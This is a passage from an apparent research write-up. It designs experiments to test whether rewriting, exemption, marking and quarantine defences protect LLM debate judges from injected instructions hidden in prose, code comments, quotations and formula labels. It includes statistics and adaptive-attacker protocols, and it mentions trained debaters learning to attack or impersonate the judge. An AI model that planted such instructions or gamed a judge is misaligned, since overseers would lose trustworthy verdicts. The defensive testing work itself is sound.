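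The most important comparison is between full rewriting and exemptions, because those two arms differ only in whether the judge receives the exact text.

In every arm, the tester puts the attack in the prose, a quotation, the code or a formula. In the cooling debate, the same instruction to the judge could go in a sentence of argument, a code comment or a text label inside the formula. For the quotation, the tester would plant the instruction in the stored manual so that it passes the check against the source. The rewriter processes an attack in prose under both full rewriting and exemptions, so the attack's success rate should be about the same in both. If it succeeds more often with exemptions, the placeholders have probably made the text harder to rewrite.

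The attack should support the correct answer in half the debates. If it always supported the wrong one, a drop in accuracy might only mean that the extra text had confused the judge. Liu and colleagues used this design in their detective debates. They estimated the shift as half the difference between side A's chance of winning when A used the manipulation and A's chance when B used it.

They also kept the other side's turns unchanged, so the opponent never answered the manipulated text. That is a fair test of an attack in the last turn, when nobody can reply. For an attack in an earlier turn, the tester should generate new replies from the opponent, because the opponent may point out the attack. The control debates need new replies too, because otherwise the comparison would partly measure the effect of replacing the replies.

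### Harmless text of the same length

Adding any text to a turn can change the verdict. Khan and colleagues found that model judges favoured longer arguments, even when they were worse. Each attack therefore needs a harmless control with the same number of tokens in the same place:

| Attack | Harmless control |
|---|---|
| Order to the judge in a code comment | Comment giving the units of the readings |
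| Order to the judge in a quotation | Real instruction from the manual to its operators |
| Optimised string in a variable name | Random string |
| Order to the judge in a formula's text label | Label naming the temperature scale |

The control for the quotation is a command because a judge might react to any imperative sentence. "Operators must clean the sensor after each use" would work, but the rule about early readings would not, because it is evidence and should affect the verdict. *Jagged Judges* (2026) describes a consistency check for judges in which ten of the runs add a random string to the input.

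### What to count

The main measure is how many verdicts flip towards the attacker's side beyond the number that flip with harmless text. Let $N$ be the number of debates that the attacker's side loses when nothing is added. Of those, it wins $A$ with the attack and $C$ with the control:

$$\text{excess flip rate} = \frac{A - C}{N}$$

Suppose the attacker's side loses 300 debates, then wins 45 of them when the attack is added and 15 when the control is added instead. The excess flip rate is 15% minus 5%, or 10%. Reporting 15% would attribute to the attack some verdict changes that harmless text also produces.

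A pipeline could score well on this measure by throwing away evidence, so the tester needs three more:

- Accuracy on clean debates is the share of debates without an attack in which the judge picks the correct answer.
- Damage is the share of exempt spans whose content changes on the way to the judge. A program can compare quotations with their source, run the old and new code on the same inputs, and check that two formulas are equivalent. With quarantine, the equivalent measure is the share of the reader's answers that are wrong.
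- False alarms are harmless spans that the pipeline rejects or flags as attacks. The tester should report the rate for legitimate commands separately, because filters are most likely to mistake those for attacks.

Some runs will produce no readable verdict. In a pilot reported in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, about 24% of one judge's verdicts were unreadable until Ayyagari (2026) enforced a fixed output format. The tester should count these runs separately, because dropping them would hide an attack that works by preventing a verdict.

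### Repeated runs and swapped order

A judge can change its verdict even when the debate stays the same. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times on identical inputs at temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from a model's output. Depending on the judge and benchmark, two runs disagreed on between 0.13% and about 10% of comparisons. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate was about 5% overall, but about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict varied across the ten runs. At a rate of 5%, 15 of 300 verdicts would change between two runs without any attack.

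Lowering the temperature only partly prevents verdicts from changing between runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering it from one to zero cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering it just to reduce noise, since that can also change the quantity being measured. The tester should use the operator's real setting and run each debate several times. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs.

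The verdict for a debate can then be the majority of its five runs. Counting a flip whenever any run changes would be a mistake, because if each run had a 5% chance of flipping, at least one of five independent runs would flip 23% of the time. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticise a published comparison that gave one jailbreak 392 attempts per request and the other only one. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

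Two further checks come from *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), which measures how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. Kaplan first compared each model with itself, where the true difference is zero. On one set of questions, 2 of 40 comparisons wrongly showed a difference, about what chance would produce. He then confirmed that his method could detect a change he had caused on purpose. An operator can likewise compare two sets of runs on the control debates, then try an attack known to work without rewriting. If that attack fails in the arm with no rewriting, the operator can learn nothing about the defences from its failure in the other arms.

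The order of the debaters matters too. Khan and colleagues found that their model judges preferred answers in certain positions. Subtracting the control rate removes a simple position preference, but an attack may work only when it is the last thing the judge reads. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, every debate appeared in both orders. This was easy because the debaters wrote each round without seeing each other's new argument. If the second debater replies to the first, the tester has to generate a new debate for the reversed order.

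### How many debates the test needs

Suppose an attack never succeeds in 300 independent debates. Its true success rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate $p$ at which 300 failures in a row would have a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 1\%$$

This bound is one-sided. The exact two-sided interval has an upper limit of 1.2%. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software library that includes this interval method.

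Repeated runs don't count as extra debates. Sixty debates with five runs each also give 300 verdicts, but if the five runs always agree, there are only 60 independent results and the upper bound rises to 4.9%. The same problem arises when several debates use the same manual or program. In one benchmark with groups of related questions, Miller found that accounting for the groups tripled the standard error. If all 300 debates use the same attack text, the bound applies only to that text.

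Comparing two arms takes more debates than showing that an attack is rare. Suppose the verdict flips 5% of the time with full rewriting and 10% with exemptions. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, with separate debates in each arm, the tester needs

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2} \approx 435$$

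debates per arm. Here $p_1 = 0.05$, $p_2 = 0.10$ and $\bar{p}$ is their average, 0.075.

The proposed experiment uses the same debates in every arm, so the results can be compared with McNemar's test, a paired test that uses only the debates where the two arms give different results. Suppose 4% of debates flip in both arms, 1% flip only with full rewriting and 6% flip only with exemptions. The overall rates are still 5% and 10%, but now about 220 debates are enough. Around 13 of them would flip only with exemptions and two only with full rewriting. If the arms were equally safe, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be less than 1%. With so few disagreements, the tester should use the exact form of the test, which needs somewhat more debates. If flips in one arm were unrelated to flips in the other, pairing would not reduce the number of debates needed.

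Five arms give ten pairwise comparisons for each location, or 40 in all, and some will look significant by chance. Holm's correction, another method in Chandrahas's library, would require the smallest of the 40 p-values to be below 0.00125. The split of 13 to two would fail because its p-value is 0.007. If the tester named only three main comparisons in advance (exemptions against full rewriting for quotations, code and formulas), the threshold would be 0.017 and the same result would pass.

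With 300 debates, five arms, four locations, both orders and five runs, testing one class of attack requires 120,000 verdicts for the attacks and controls, plus 15,000 for the debates with no added text. This is a large number, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* analysed more than 75,000 verdicts from model judges. Cutting runs would reduce precision less than cutting debates. In Miller's worked example, using four runs per question instead of one halves the variance, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

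### Changing the correct answer

Comparing flip rates shows how often an attack works, but not which verdicts it changed. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems* (Liu, Kondo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check individual verdicts when the judge compares a submitted answer with a known correct one.

They define a blind attack as a submission that gets the same verdict whatever the correct answer is. If $q$ is the question, $\hat{a}$ the submission and $a$ the correct answer, the verdict is independent of $a$ once $q$ and $\hat{a}$ are fixed:

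$$\text{verdict} \perp a \mid q, \hat{a}$$

To detect such an attack, the operator judges the submission twice, the second time with a deliberately false reference answer such as "Penguin". An honest answer should pass the first time and fail the second. A submission that passes both times is probably an attack, and one that fails the first time is wrong.

The attack in their experiment was a reworded copy of the question, submitted in place of an answer. They tested 600 attacks and 600 correct answers on each judge:

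| Judge | Attacks accepted, normal judging | Attacks accepted, both checks | Correct answers flagged as attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 371 | 127 | 17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 589 | 1 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 575 | 2 | 19 |
| o1 | 599 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma-12B | 481 | 15 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 523 | 33 | 375 |

The method worked very well for the stronger OpenAI models, but these results probably overstate its effectiveness. The normal prompt told the judge to accept any input that "aligns with the question", which a reworded question arguably does. The prompt for the second check repeated this instruction and added that rephrased questions also counted, so the judges may have been following their instructions both times. Liu, Kondo and colleagues did not report results for direct orders to the judge, because early trials suggested that modern models mostly resisted them.

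Some attacks also fall outside the definition. An instruction to accept the submission unless the reference answer looks absurd would pass the first check and fail the second, just like an honest answer. An optimised string that raises the chance of acceptance without guaranteeing it might do the same. The method also needs a known correct answer, which the judge in a real debate doesn't have.

In a test, however, the operator can change the evidence so that the other side ought to win. For the cooling debate, the operator could add a line of code that discards readings from the first minute, while keeping the suspicious comment. The complaint about early readings would then be false, and a judge that relied on the code should reverse its verdict. If it reverses only when the comment is removed, the comment is probably determining the verdict. The run without the comment is necessary because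 a judge that never understood the code wouldn't reverse either way. This adaptation is a proposal, and its detection rate is unknown.

### An attacker who knows the rules

Testing with fixed attacks gives only a lower limit on the danger. Several marking defences that had stopped nearly all fixed attacks failed against attackers who could adapt to them. The tester should therefore give an attacking model the parser's rules, the length limits and a description of the marking or quarantine, and let it revise its attacks over repeated attempts.

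The attacker should practise on judges whose verdicts have no effect on real decisions, such as an isolated copy of the production judge and at least one unrelated model. Testing only on the unrelated model could mislead, since JudgeDeceiver's strings transferred well between some judges and badly between others. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend specifying such conditions, including whether the attacker could practise on the target itself, before comparing success rates.

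The tester also needs to hide the debates used for the final measurement from the attacker, which could otherwise tailor its text to them. Some attack types need to be kept from the people who build the defence, because they could tune it to recognise only those types. The attacker then submits one attack per debate, and the tester repeats the measurement after giving the attacker different amounts of practice. Twenty-five practice attempts would represent an outsider and 1,000 a determined attacker, though a debater in training could have far more.

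### What each result would mean

| Result | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks fail even without rewriting | The attacks are too weak to test the defences | Find an attack that works on the unprotected judge |
| Full rewriting is safe but exemptions are not | Exact text carries the attack | Exempt fewer kinds of text, or quarantine them |
| Attacks in prose survive rewriting | The rewriter restates or obeys orders | Replace or retrain the rewriter |
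| Only quotations are unsafe | Someone can plant text in the source | Choose and inspect sources before the debate |
| Only code is unsafe | Comments, strings or names influence the judge | Remove comments, or show the result of running the code |
| Only formulas are unsafe | Labels or hidden source text reach the judge | Rebuild formulas from permitted symbols |
| Marking stops fixed attacks but not adaptive ones | The judge still reads and acts on the text | Quarantine the spans |
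| Quarantine is unsafe | The attack changes the reader's answers | Ask narrower questions, or use a program as the reader |
| Harmless commands flip as many verdicts as attacks | The judge reacts to commands in general | Correct the judge before blaming injection |
| Attacks fail but clean accuracy drops | The defence removes evidence | Restore the spans that honest debaters need |

These causes are only likely. If code is unsafe, for example, the tester can delete the comments and repeat the test to see whether they were responsible. An arm may also be unsafe even if the test finds no difference. Kaplan reports how large a change each comparison could miss, and the operator should decide in advance how large an excess flip rate is acceptable.

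Repairs can also conflict. Suppose exemptions give 85% accuracy on clean debates and an excess flip rate of 12%, while quarantine gives 78% and 2%. Suppose also that every attack supports the wrong answer and that a share $q$ of debates contains one. The accuracy of each arm, in per cent, is then roughly:

$$\text{exemptions: } 85(1 - 0.12q), \qquad \text{quarantine: } 78(1 - 0.02q)$$

Quarantine gives more correct verdicts only if more than about 81% of debates contain an attack. That rate is implausible for occasional outside attackers, but a debater in training could reach it if it learned to attack routinely, as the solver trained without a critic learned to routinely impersonate the judge.
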